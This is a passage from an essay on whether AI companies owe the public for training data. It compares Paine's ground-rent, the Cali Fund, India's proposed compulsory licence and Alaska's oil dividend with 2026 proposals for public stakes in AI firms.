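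Models can also help with upkeep. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites interviews in which some Wikipedia editors and experts expect AI tools to make editors more productive, while others fear misinformation and damage to collaboration. A few months before Stenberg ended curl's rewards, he praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of real bugs in it.

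The clearest case of an AI developer giving something back to the public is in biology. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that scientists had worked out and deposited in a public archive over five decades. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, free for anyone to use. The archive then held fewer than 200,000 structures, so the public received far more structures than it had contributed, although predictions are less reliable than measurements.

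A chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked. When a programmer solved a problem on Stack Overflow, others with the same problem could find the solution, and anyone could correct it. If the programmer works through the problem in a private chat instead, they save time, but nothing is added to the public archive. The company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation and learn from it, so it can accumulate new knowledge privately even while everything it copied from the web remains free.

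## Thomas Paine's plan to compensate everyone for lost common land

The commissioners at Barton gave land only to people with a recognised right, and the *Bartz* settlement pays only people with rights in the listed books. In 1797 Thomas Paine, an English-born pamphleteer who had supported the American and French revolutions, proposed a payment that didn't require proof of such a right. He argued that private landownership had deprived everyone of their share of the earth, so everyone should receive money for it, including people whose families had never grazed a cow on a common.

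### Why landowners owe a rent

In *Agrarian Justice*, Paine started from the claim that nobody made the earth, so in its natural state it belonged to everyone. Farming then made land about ten times as valuable. He thought the people who did this work owned the value they added, as did anyone who inherited or bought it from them. But the improvements can't be separated from the soil, so their owners ended up owning the soil too. In return, he argued, they owe the community a "ground-rent".

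Suppose a wild field is worth £10, and clearing and draining it raises its value to £100. In Paine's view, the farmer owns the added £90, but the original £10 belonged to everybody, and the farmer should pay for keeping it. Paine did not want to divide up the land, because he thought that would rob the farmer of the £90. He also did not want people to return to hunting, because a country that lived by hunting could feed only about a tenth as many people.

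Paine called the payment "a right, and not a charity", so everyone would be entitled to it, rich or poor, though people who didn't want the money could leave it in the fund. He did not blame the present owners, so he proposed to collect the money only from people's estates when they died.

Paine also argued that nobody born into a civilised country should be worse off than if they had been born before civilisation began, and he thought millions of poor Europeans were worse off than the Native Americans of his day. This argument about harm would not justify paying a rich landowner's daughter, because civilisation has not made her poorer. Paine's plan would pay her too, so it depends on the argument about ownership, which covers her because she lost her share of the wild earth like everyone else.

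### Fifteen pounds at 21

Everyone would receive £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. According to interest.co.nz (2026), a male farm labourer at the time might earn about £28 a year if he had work all year round, so £15 was about half a year's wages. Paine pointed out that a young couple with £15 each could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres.

To pay for this, he proposed taxing estates at a tenth of their value, or about a fifth if the owner had no direct heirs. The prime minister, William Pitt, had estimated all the property in England at £1,300 million. Paine guessed that it changed hands by death about once every 30 years, so roughly £43.3 million would be inherited each year.

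| Paine's fund for England | £ a year |
|---|---:|
| A tenth of £30 million passing to direct heirs | 3,000,000 |
| A fifth of £13.3 million passing to others | 2,666,666 |
| **Total income** | **5,666,666** |
| £10 each for 400,000 people over 50 | 4,000,000 |
| £15 each for 90,000 people turning 21 | 1,350,000 |
| Left over for blind and disabled people under 50 | 316,666 |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and Paine admitted that poor health had kept him from calculating more carefully. The tax rate has a deeper problem. A tenth fits his estimate that farming had made land ten times as valuable, but Pitt's £1,300 million also included personal property, such as goods and money, which had never been part of the uncultivated land.

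### Enough, and as good

A century earlier, John Locke's *Second Treatise* had also started from the premise that the earth belonged to everyone. Locke thought that people own their labour and come to own what they mix it with, such as the acorns they gather or the wild field they plough, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because other people still have a whole river.

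Someone turning 21 in Paine's England could not find an unclaimed field as good as the ones their neighbours had. The condition that owners leave enough land, and as good, for others no longer held, and Paine's ground-rent is one answer to what owners owe when that happens.

Locke might have replied that the landless already had something better. He thought an acre of farmland produced at least ten times as much as an acre left to nature, and that an English day labourer lived better than a king in America. Paine disagreed about the facts. The radical writer Thomas Spence gave a simpler answer in a dialogue between a poor woman and the aristocracy. When the aristocrats tell her that she gets bread and beef in place of wild fruit, she asks, "Have we not to purchase these things before we enjoy them?"

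Locke's argument did not justify enclosing an English common. He thought such a common belonged to a particular parish under the law of the land, and that nobody could enclose any of it without the consent of all the other commoners. Parliament usually required the consent of only the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the property.

### Spence's reply to Paine

Spence had been arguing for more than twenty years that land belonged to everyone, and was disappointed by what Paine did with the idea. Spence wrote in *The Rights of Infants* that under Paine's plan people would sell their birthright for "a mess of porridge".

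In Spence's plan, each parish would own all its land and buildings. Spence thought the men had been too slow to defend their rights, so a committee of women would let the property to the highest bidders on seven-year leases. After paying for government, repairs and officials' salaries, the committee would divide the remaining rent equally every three months among everyone in the parish, including day-old babies. The former landowners could keep their gold, furniture and cattle.

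In 1798 Spence put the dividend at almost £10 a person each year, according to interest.co.nz, but the economist Thomas Malthus doubted it would be that high. Malthus was probably right, because the dividend would cost about £75 million a year for Paine's population of 7.5 million. Spence expected it to use two-thirds of the rent, so total rent would have to exceed £110 million. That is over 8% of Pitt's figure for the value of all the property in England, and the law then capped interest on loans at 5%.

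Paine allowed the public only a tenth because he credited the other nine-tenths to private improvement. Spence also objected that labourers had ploughed the fields and built the houses, and that their families had bought the food and paid the rents. If they all left the country at once, he wrote, the farms and towns would fall into ruin and the nobility would have to go back to hunting.

This is a good answer to a landowner who takes credit for everything, but it supports paying labourers, and Spence wanted to pay merchants and babies just as much. His observation about location supports his plan better. When a street becomes good for trade, shopkeepers bid against each other for premises until the landlord gets most of the gain. A tenth of the £30 a year that a tenant paid for the meadow near a growing town is only £3, but £20 of that rent was economic rent, which the owner had done nothing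 to earn.

Spence would have taken the whole £30, including the £10 that pays for hedges and drainage. A farmer with a seven-year lease would have little reason to drain a field if the parish could raise the rent as soon as the lease ended.

### From land to inherited knowledge

Paine needed a different reason to tax personal property, since people had made it. He called such property "the effect of society", because someone living alone on an island, or even a continent, could never become rich. He concluded that anyone who becomes rich among other people owes some of that wealth back to them.

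*Unjust Deserts* (Alperovitz and Daly, 2008) makes a similar argument about knowledge, attributing up to 90% of current output to what earlier generations left behind. In *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from the book, Daly points out that output per hour of work has risen about fifteenfold since 1870, though people are no cleverer and work no harder. For the 90% figure, the excerpt cites Robert Solow, who calculated that nearly 90% of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 came from technical change in a broad sense, and William Baumol, who credited innovation since 1870 with nearly 90% of today's output.

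Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI research, reached a similar figure by comparing rich and poor countries. He thought laziness could not explain why some countries were so poor. He believed rich countries owed at least 90% of their income to social capital, by which he meant mainly stored knowledge, especially the skills of running organisations and governments. He argued that this could justify a 90% income tax, but thought 70% would be enough in the United States. About half of the money would pay for government programmes, and the rest would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year.

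The agreement on 90% is less impressive than it looks, because Solow's figure covers whatever labour and capital could not account for in 40 years of growth. Simon's comparison is also a poor guide to the value of books and websites. People in poor countries can read many of the same physics textbooks, so published knowledge cannot explain most of the gap in income. Working courts, experienced colleagues and a reliable electricity supply probably explain more.

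In a 2009 review of *Unjust Deserts*, Bradley Watson objected that if past generations made today's wealth, any debt is owed to them, not to people alive today. He thought the living repay it by passing on something of their own. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) partly answers this objection by arguing that AI companies also depend on what people provide today, such as schools, laboratories, power grids and the digital commons. But the companies already pay for some of this through taxes, wages and electricity bills.

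Daly answers that nobody created the inheritance alone, so nobody deserves more of it than anyone else. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the people who use it owe money. Paine asked for money because two farmers cannot both plough the same field, whereas knowledge can be free for everyone to use, as works in the public domain are.

### Does an AI company owe a ground-rent?

Culture differs from a wild field because people made it. A novelist could therefore object that any payment for her novel should go to her, not to a public dividend. Supporters of a dividend can accept this and still claim a share for everyone else, because copyrights expire, no one alive invented algebra or English grammar, and nobody will identify most of the people who explained things on internet forums. A company could owe the novelist for her book and the public for the rest, much as Paine's farmer kept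 £90 of the field's value and owed the public for £10.

Locke's river is a more serious problem. A company that trains on a text leaves every word where it was, so other people still have enough, and as good. The ground-rent also depends on scarcity. If identical meadows stretched for miles around the town, no tenant would pay £30 for one. Any company with enough computers can train on the public web, so competition should lower the price of models and pass much of the benefit to users. If a company keeps making unusually high profits, the reason is probably something its rivals lack, such as better chips, secret methods or a head start.

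Critics can answer that people need enough ways to earn a living as well as enough to read. A translator who loses her customers to an AI model can still read every book in the library, but Paine's argument about harm would support compensating her if AI has left her worse off. It gives no reason to pay her neighbour, whose job is safe and who now gets cheap translations. Paying both as a matter of right requires the ownership argument, which is much weaker for texts than for land.

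It is also hard to explain why AI companies should pay when other businesses use the same knowledge for free. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives an example that opponents of payment might use. A software engineer reads a blog post about the Rust programming language, uses it to make her company's products faster, and gets a promotion. Hardly anyone would say she owes the blogger part of her raise.

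*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* distinguishes between benefiting passively from public knowledge, as everyone does, and making a huge industrial effort to turn it into AI systems. The astrophysicist P. K. G. Williams also emphasises the scale, and adds that no company could ask everyone for consent. But search engines also copied the web on a huge scale without asking everyone, and few people thought this entitled the public to a dividend.

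A more consistent answer is to charge everyone. The engineer owes the blogger nothing, but she pays income tax on her raise. Paine would have taxed every estate, and Simon every income. Alperovitz suggested a yearly wealth tax of 2% on the richest 5% of American households to pay for education grants. On this view, AI companies should pay because they are profitable, and perhaps pay more if an unusually large part of their profit is economic rent, but there is no case for a special tax on training.

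### What it would cost to write a training corpus

Kandpal and Raffel tried to price the work in training corpora. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated what it would cost to pay people to write, from scratch, as much text as each model was trained on. They compared this with the cost of training each model, which covered computer hardware, energy and, for some models, staff salaries.

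The estimate uses deliberately low figures. It is based on hypothetical writers who produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a novel would cost $150 and a trillion words about $2.1 billion. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, although its publisher spent about $32 million on the fifteenth edition, not counting printing.

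Even so, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model. It cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Of the ten organisations compared, the text cost more than a tenth of yearly revenue for eight, and more than all of it for three.

The price per word is low, but the number of words may be much too high. A company that had to pay for text would buy less of it and choose more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel themselves cite research in which developers trained a model on the same text four times with little loss of quality. The ratios also depend on the cost of training, so if engineers halve that cost, the ratios double even though the text is no more valuable.

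The study also cannot support Williams's claim that most of a model's value comes from its training material, because replacing something can cost far more than it is worth. A farmer who replaced the sunlight on a wheat field with electric lamps would spend much more than the wheat could sell for. Writers may deserve payment because writing, unlike sunlight, takes work, but that is an argument about fairness and doesn't show how much of a company's income their work produced.

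### One writer or all of them

Suppose nine people each record the sayings of a local dialect, and a company uses the recordings to build a translation app. The app works with any four of the nine collections but not with fewer, and it earns £900 after ordinary expenses.

| What the company loses | What the app still earns | Fall in earnings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one collection | £900 | £0 |
| Any five collections | £900 | £0 |
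| All nine collections | £0 | £900 |
| Its own engineers | £0 | £900 |

If each person were paid only for what their own collection adds, all nine would get nothing, as with the 10,000 novels. As a group they could claim the whole £900, since the app depends on them. But so could the engineers, and paying both groups would cost £1,800, twice what the app earns.

Spence's argument about the departing labourers has the same weakness. England would have collapsed without them, but it would also have collapsed without seed or ploughs. Daly made a similar mistake in *Unjust Deserts*, an interview with James Lardner. He said that someone else would have written Bill Gates's software if Gates had never been born, but that there would be no computers without inherited knowledge. This compares the loss of one entrepreneur with the loss of all inherited knowledge. Programmers could have managed if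 any one earlier computer language had never existed, and there would have been no software industry if there had been no entrepreneurs.

Kandpal and Raffel mention methods from cooperative game theory that try to divide the credit more sensibly. The best known is the Shapley value, which is calculated by imagining the participants arriving in random order and crediting the £900 to whoever's arrival makes the app work. The company is equally likely to have any number of the collectors ahead of it, from none to nine. Its arrival makes the app work if at least four collectors are already there, which happens six times in ten. On average, the company gets £540 and each collector gets £40.

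If the app needed eight of the nine collections, the company would get only £180 and each collector £80. So even as a group, people get a smaller share when their contributions are easier to replace. The split also depends on who counts as a separate participant. If the nine collectors formed an association that counted as one participant, the same method would split the £900 equally between the association and the company, giving each collector £50. Nobody can determine from the recordings whether to count the collectors as nine participants or one.

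### Paying individuals or paying everyone

To measure exactly what one text adds to a model, a company would have to retrain the model without that text. Kandpal and Raffel report that many methods of estimating the contribution are still impractical for large models, and that those needing less computation are probably too inaccurate to decide anyone's pay. Most web pages also don't record their authors in a form that software can read. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, which would give contributors a percentage of revenue and spare small companies a large upfront bill, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money.

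Individual payment works better for material that is hard to replace. The synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect depends on recordings by one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa, so a company that wanted those recordings would have to bargain with her or her iwi. Someone who wrote one of a thousand explanations of the same Python error has no such bargaining power, however helpful the explanation was.

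A common dividend avoids this problem because nobody has to prove what they contributed. Paine did not ask which field a person's ancestors had lost. But a government still has to decide how much to collect, and the cost of writing the corpus is little help. Kandpal and Raffel put that cost at more than $10 billion for each of several recent corpora. Dividing $10 billion equally among eight billion people would give each person a single payment of $1.25. Pricing the corpus at the *Britannica*'s actual cost per word would raise that payment to nearly $500.

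Vincent (2026) proposes a "presumptive commons-rent tax", which a company could avoid by tracing its model's capabilities to the data behind them. This would give companies a reason to reveal their sources, which many now keep secret. But tracing a capability to its sources does not determine how to divide the income from it. The company with the dialect app, for example, could name all nine collectors and still dispute how much of the £900 it owed them.

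## Payment into a common pool: the Cali Fund and India's licence proposal

A common pool can raise money for a shared source without anyone working out what each part of the source was worth. Companies pay in a fixed share of their income, and the pool's managers divide the money by a separate rule. The United Nations already has such a pool for genetic data, the Cali Fund, and in December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed one for AI training.

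### The Cali Fund

Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals, fungi and microbes in databases that anyone may use for free. Drug companies use the sequences to develop medicines, and seed companies use them to improve crops. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recognises each country's rights over its natural resources, and many countries expect a share of the benefits from companies that take samples of their plants or microbes. But a company may not need a sample if it can download the sequence.

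Charging separately for each sequence would not work. Suppose a company designs an enzyme for washing powder after comparing 5,000 bacterial sequences from 60 countries. The company could have designed it without any one of them, and nobody can tell from the enzyme which ones it used. The sequences also remain available to everyone else after the company uses them. Web pages used for AI training pose the same problem, because they are open and non-rival, and nobody can trace most of a chatbot's answers to particular pages.

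The countries that negotiated the Cali Fund started with a stronger claim than AI's critics have, because governments have sovereign rights over their genetic resources but not over algebra or English grammar. The money also had an obvious use, since species can die out if nobody protects them.

According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Guide to the Cali Fund* (2026), 196 governments created the payment system in 2022 and made it operational at a 2024 summit in Cali, Colombia. The fund opened in February 2025. It asks drug and cosmetics makers, biotechnology firms, and plant and animal breeders to pay, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The suggested rate is 1% of yearly profit or 0.1% of revenue.

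A company with $10 billion in revenue and $1 billion in profit would owe $10 million whether it paid 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. If its profit fell to $200 million, it would owe only $2 million based on profit, but still $10 million based on revenue.

Half of the fund is for the needs of Indigenous peoples and local communities, as they define those needs themselves. The rest is for developing countries and countries moving to a market economy. At the October 2026 summit in Armenia, the president of the meeting proposed a temporary formula for dividing both halves, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. Leaving aside running costs, it would divide the $10 million like this:

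| Recipients | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developing and transition countries | $4.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | $0.5 million |
| Eligible countries, by an index of their biodiversity | $3.5 million |
| Eligible countries, in equal shares | $1.0 million |
| Eligible countries, with more for those with lower incomes | $0.5 million |

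The Cali Fund can distribute money without anyone knowing where the bacteria used in a washing powder came from. A country with species-rich forests receives more than one with few species, even if no company has ever used a genetic sequence from those forests.

### Twenty months of voluntary payment

By 20 October 2026 the fund had received $7,085. Two British companies, Prozomix and TierraViva AI, had paid $5,000 and $1,000, and E-BIOM of Belgium had paid $1,085. Two others had pledged a further $3,571. The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. The company in the example would owe about 1,400 times the amount the fund had received.

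The president's draft would let the fund's steering committee use the temporary formula only if contributions reached $150 million. Fifteen companies of that size could contribute that much in a year, but the fund cannot require them to.

If a drug company pays $10 million into the Cali Fund, rivals that pay nothing can still use the same databases. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the AFP news agency that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Hardin's herders faced a similar choice, but at Törbel an official fined people who sent too many cows to the shared pasture. According to Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, no country yet has a law that rewards companies for paying into the fund.

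The drug industry blames the fund's design. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the industry's international federation lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and misjudges how companies use the data to discover medicines. Companies also want countries to accept the fund's certificates as proof of payment, so that they don't pay twice. That seems reasonable, and governments have not yet settled the certificates' legal effect.

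The draft also calls for a study of charging by product. If only a tenth of the example company's profit came from products that used the data, its bill would fall from $10 million to $1 million. But someone would then have to determine which products had used the data, bringing back much of the tracing the pool was meant to avoid.

Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, and its unfinished rules may explain some of the delay. But three companies paid anyway, and the unfinished rules are a poor explanation for receipts this small. A voluntary fund for AI training would probably do little better. AI companies do pay Wikimedia Enterprise, but they get a service in return.

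### India's compulsory licence

The Indian committee, which works under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, wanted to make payment compulsory. It called its working paper *One Nation One License One Payment*. Technology companies had asked for a broad exception that would let them train for free. According to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*, the committee rejected the exception because it would leave creators, especially smaller ones, with little control or compensation.

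Instead, the committee proposed a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use protected works for a set fee without the owners' consent. AI developers could train on any copyright work they had lawful access to. Once they began earning money from a model, they would owe a fixed percentage of their worldwide revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and review it every three years.

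A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and divide it among organisations that each represent one class of work, such as books or music. Those organisations would pay the creators who had registered works with them, including non-members.

Under India's proposal, creators could not refuse to let developers train on their work, as the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) notes. A novelist who didn't want her books in a model at any price would just get a royalty, whereas Te Hiku's guardianship licence lets Te Hiku turn developers away. The committee said a free exception would deny small creators control, but its proposal would pay them without giving them that control.

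The argument for compulsion is that one licence for everything would prevent Heller's anticommons, because no owner could hold out for more. But critics in India object to losing a right that the government had recently defended. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* notes that in February 2024 the same ministry considered existing law adequate and expected developers to ask permission for commercial uses outside the law's exceptions.

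The licence would also apply to past training. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, points out that the lawful-access requirement would apply only to future training. A company that had already trained on pirated books could therefore pay the royalty and escape liability for them. Indian authors might lose the kind of claim that won about $3,000 a title in *Bartz*.

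Developers also have objections. They would pay on revenue even in years when they made a loss. They would have little influence over the rate, since they and the copyright owners would each have only one representative on the committee that sets it. And a developer whose training infringes no copyright does not need a licence.

In July 2026 a Delhi judge, Justice Amit Bansal, gave developers some support on that last point. The news agency ANI is suing OpenAI for training on its articles, and Bansal refused its request for a temporary order against the company. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Bansal held provisionally that the training was fair dealing, India's exception for certain purposes such as private use and research. He also thought that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences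 from many sources.

The committee's plan requires only one licence, so the judge's economic worry does not count against it. The finding of fair dealing is more damaging. Parliament could still order developers to pay, but the royalty would then be closer to a tax on AI revenue than to a price for permission. *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law has no general fair use exception like the American one.

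The government has not turned the proposal into law. The committee promised a second paper on whether works made with AI can have copyright by February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the paper had not appeared.

### Dividing the money without tracing

India's royalty collective would first have to split the money between books, music, film and other classes of work. Developers would report how much of each they had used. The law school doubts that these reports would be accurate, because a training corpus contains duplicates and works whose copyright has expired. A film also contains a script, music and photography, each of which may have its own copyright.

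Dividing the money within a class is harder still. One option is to pay the same amount for every registered work. Suppose the organisation for books has $10 million and 100,000 registered titles, so each title earns $100. If people then register another 900,000 books that they wrote with AI, each title earns $10. Someone who registered 1,000 of these books collects $10,000, while a novelist with one book gets $10 instead of $100.

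The law school thinks the plan requires no proof that a developer used a registered work, so much depends on the overdue second paper. If AI-written books have no copyright, the organisation can reject them, but it must first identify them, and the law school thinks nobody can do this at a reasonable cost.

The committee's other option is to pay more for works judged valuable by signs such as website traffic, citations and awards. These measure what people think of a work, which may have little to do with how much a model learns from it. A dull, clear repair manual could be more useful for training than a prize-winning novel. The largest publishers and studios might also shape the formula in their own favour, and creators who had registered without joining would have no vote on it.

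Collecting societies have dealt with a similar problem. Many countries add a small charge to the price of blank tapes and discs because people use them to copy music at home. Nobody knows which songs they copy. In Canada, the Copyright Board allotted 58.2% of the money from this charge to songwriters and music publishers, 23.8% to performers and 18% to record companies. The societies then use samples of radio play and record sales to estimate what each person is due.

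This method is rough, and it underpays musicians whose songs fans copy but radio stations don't play. It is still reasonable, because people mostly copy music they have heard or their friends have bought. A collecting society for AI training has no equally good measure. Sales might work for novels, but the number of people who read a forum post is weak evidence of how much the post improved a model.

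Austria avoided part of the problem by spending half of its levy on social and cultural institutions for artists instead of on individual payments. In 2013 the European Union's highest court accepted this in principle, as long as the institutions actually benefited the people entitled to the levy and did not discriminate against foreigners.

### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) also proposes paying out money through grants. Under its plan, a national trust would collect data from the web and license it to commercial AI developers for a share of revenue. Its trustees could require audits of the models as well as payment. Part of the revenue from an image model might go into a fund for working artists. As models replace more kinds of work, the revenue would grow and the fund could support more people.

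Grants are better suited to keeping a commons going than to repaying the people who built it. A fund could pay someone to check machine-written submissions to a free-software project. But a programmer who answered 2,000 questions on Stack Overflow and then left would get nothing from the fund, though a model may have learned from every answer. Grants also require officials to choose between applicants, so people would argue about who deserves support now instead of about past contributions.

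The trust would have more bargaining power than any single writer, but only if developers could not get the data elsewhere. Leading companies already have copies of much of the web and can collect more. Chan and colleagues therefore want ways to verify that a developer has trained only on the trust's data, and incentives and perhaps regulation to get developers to use the trust. They acknowledge that this would take a lot of political will, and that machine-written training data could make the trust's collection less important.

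If the incentives failed, the trust would need a law to stop commercial developers from collecting web pages themselves. That would give one public body control over material that many people can now copy, which is close to what Boyle called the second enclosure. The trustees could use this control well, and the proposal is meant to leave research alone. But a trust that acts for a whole nation could license Māori text over the objections of the iwi it came from.

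### Companies that train abroad

Indian copyright law covers only copying that takes place in India. The law school concludes that an American company would owe nothing under the proposed licence if it trained its model on American servers and sold access in Delhi. An Indian competitor with servers in Mumbai would owe a percentage of its worldwide revenue. The plan could therefore favour foreign companies and encourage Indian ones to train abroad.

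India could instead charge for AI services sold to Indian customers, wherever the company trained the model. Levies on blank discs work similarly. The Austrian case reached the European court because a collecting society wanted Amazon to pay the levy on discs it had sent to Austria from abroad. A charge on sales is harder to avoid by moving servers, but a government would have to justify it on grounds other than copying within its territory.

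Charging on local sales would also prevent more than one country from claiming a share of the same revenue. If 30 countries each demanded 2% of a company's worldwide revenue, the company would owe 60% of that revenue. If each country instead took 2% of local sales, the total could never exceed 2% of worldwide revenue.

The drawback is that most of the money would go to the countries with the most customers, rather than those that supplied the training material. A language community might contribute thousands of hours of speech but buy few subscriptions, so its government would collect very little. The Cali Fund bases a company's payment on its income and a country's share mostly on its wildlife. An international fund for AI could similarly base each country's share on its cultural contribution, but governments would first have to agree on how to measure that, and any measure would be harder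 to defend than an index of forests and species.

### What small developers would pay

The Cali Fund's rates are meant for larger companies. Under the 2024 decision, a company should contribute if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The Indian plan has none, though India's IT ministry suggested setting a minimum revenue.

The ministry was right, because a revenue minimum would cost the pool very little. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1.5 million in expenses would owe $20,000 on top of its loss. A company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $200 million. Exempting 100 such start-ups would reduce the pool by $2 million, or 1% of what the large company would pay.

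Even without an exemption, India's proposed royalty on revenue would be much easier on a new developer than a private deal like Google's with Reddit, because it would have no upfront fee and would cover every lawfully accessible work. If courts decide that developers can train without paying, however, any royalty is an extra burden. Reporting what is in the corpus could also cost a small team more than the royalty itself, unless small developers had to report less.

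An exemption needs rules to stop large companies from using it. A company could train its model through a subsidiary with hardly any revenue, so the revenue limit should apply to the whole corporate group. Open-weight models are more difficult, because a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it while other companies sell services that run on it. Charging those companies would raise money that the developer can't provide from the model, but they may have had no part in the training and may not know what was in the corpus.

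## Public shares in AI companies: the Alaska model and the proposals of 2026

Every year Alaska pays an equal sum to almost every resident, including babies. The money comes from a fund that the state built with its oil income. People who want the public to own part of the AI companies often cite Alaska because it has paid a common dividend, something like the one Thomas Paine proposed, for more than 40 years. But Alaska owned its oil before any company drilled for it, and no government has owned all the books, code and websites that AI companies train on.

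### How Alaska got its oil money

When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it choose more than 100 million acres of federal land and required it to keep the rights to the minerals underneath. Some of the land it chose was at Prudhoe Bay on the Arctic coast, where companies found the largest oil field in North America in 1968. As the state's tenants, the companies bid for leases and paid a royalty, usually an eighth of the value of the oil, as well as taxes.

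Alaska raised about $900 million by auctioning oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the royalties and lease income in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Ignoring shipping costs, the royalty on an $80 barrel of oil is $10, and at least $2.50 of that goes into the fund. The oil company knew the royalty rate before it spent anything on drilling.

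The state's ownership was disputed. Alaska Native peoples claimed much of the land, and their claims held up the pipeline that would carry the oil. In 1971 Congress ended those claims in exchange for about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. The land had been federal until statehood, so Congress could have kept it and shared any oil income among all Americans. Instead, the land went to a state with fewer than 250,000 people.

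But Congress had settled these questions by the time oil began to flow in 1977. AI companies trained their models and sold shares to investors before any government asked for a royalty. A public stake would therefore mean changing existing ownership.

### A thousand dollars a year

Alaska first planned to pay adults $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down this plan, ruling that the state could not pay long-standing residents more as a reward for past contributions. Alaska then paid $1,000 to everyone who qualified. As in Paine's plan, nobody had to show what they or their ancestors had contributed.

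The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend made people work less in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). No other state is much like Alaska, so they compared it with a weighted mix of states that had similar employment before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while extra spending in shops and restaurants created jobs for others. This is good evidence about a dividend of one or two thousand dollars, but people might respond very differently to a payment they could live on.

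The dividend also reduces poverty. In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year, or 2 to 3% of the state's population, above the poverty line.

Alaskans have argued about the size of the dividend for years. The state used to set it by a formula in state law based on the fund's average earnings over five years. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, which cut the dividend to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year and ruled that the legislature has to approve the payment each year, like other spending. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022, including a special energy payment, and $1,000 each in 2025.

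The Alaska fund holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Five percent of that would be about $6,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. The state withdraws about 5% a year but spends most of it on public services, and Alaska has no state income tax. Reducing the dividend is one way to avoid taxes, but it is harder on poor people, because a $1,000 cut is 5% of a $20,000 income and 0.5% of a $200,000 income.

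### The proposals of 2026

Five proposals would give the American public, or some of it, a share in AI companies.

| Proposal | Funding | Control | Beneficiaries and payout | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half the stock of large AI companies | Seven commissioners | Americans, through payments and services worth 5% of the fund a year | Introduced in June, not law |
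| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Partly AI companies | A national fund | Every US citizen, through a share of the returns | Policy paper |
| Reported OpenAI stake | 5% of OpenAI, perhaps with similar stakes in rivals | Undecided | Perhaps American households, through investment accounts | Early talks reported in July |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, perhaps more later | A company that Anthropic owns | Undecided, perhaps charities or particular groups | Announced in October, subject to stockholder approval |
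| Musk's pledge | One new SpaceX share and one of Musk's own per child | Each child's account | American children, through shares they own | First shares promised for December |

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI services, computing, data centres or advanced robotics. A smaller company would owe the tax once it reached that threshold. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business within 90 days.

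*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, bases its $7 trillion estimate on stock prices at the time. For the fund to reach that size, the companies' AI businesses would have to be worth about $14 trillion. That total depends heavily on what Congress counted as AI. A search engine that writes its own answers, for example, could be classified either way.

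OpenAI had proposed a public fund in April. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes it as a way to spread ownership as machines do more of the work and wages matter less. The fund would invest in AI companies and a wide range of other businesses. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

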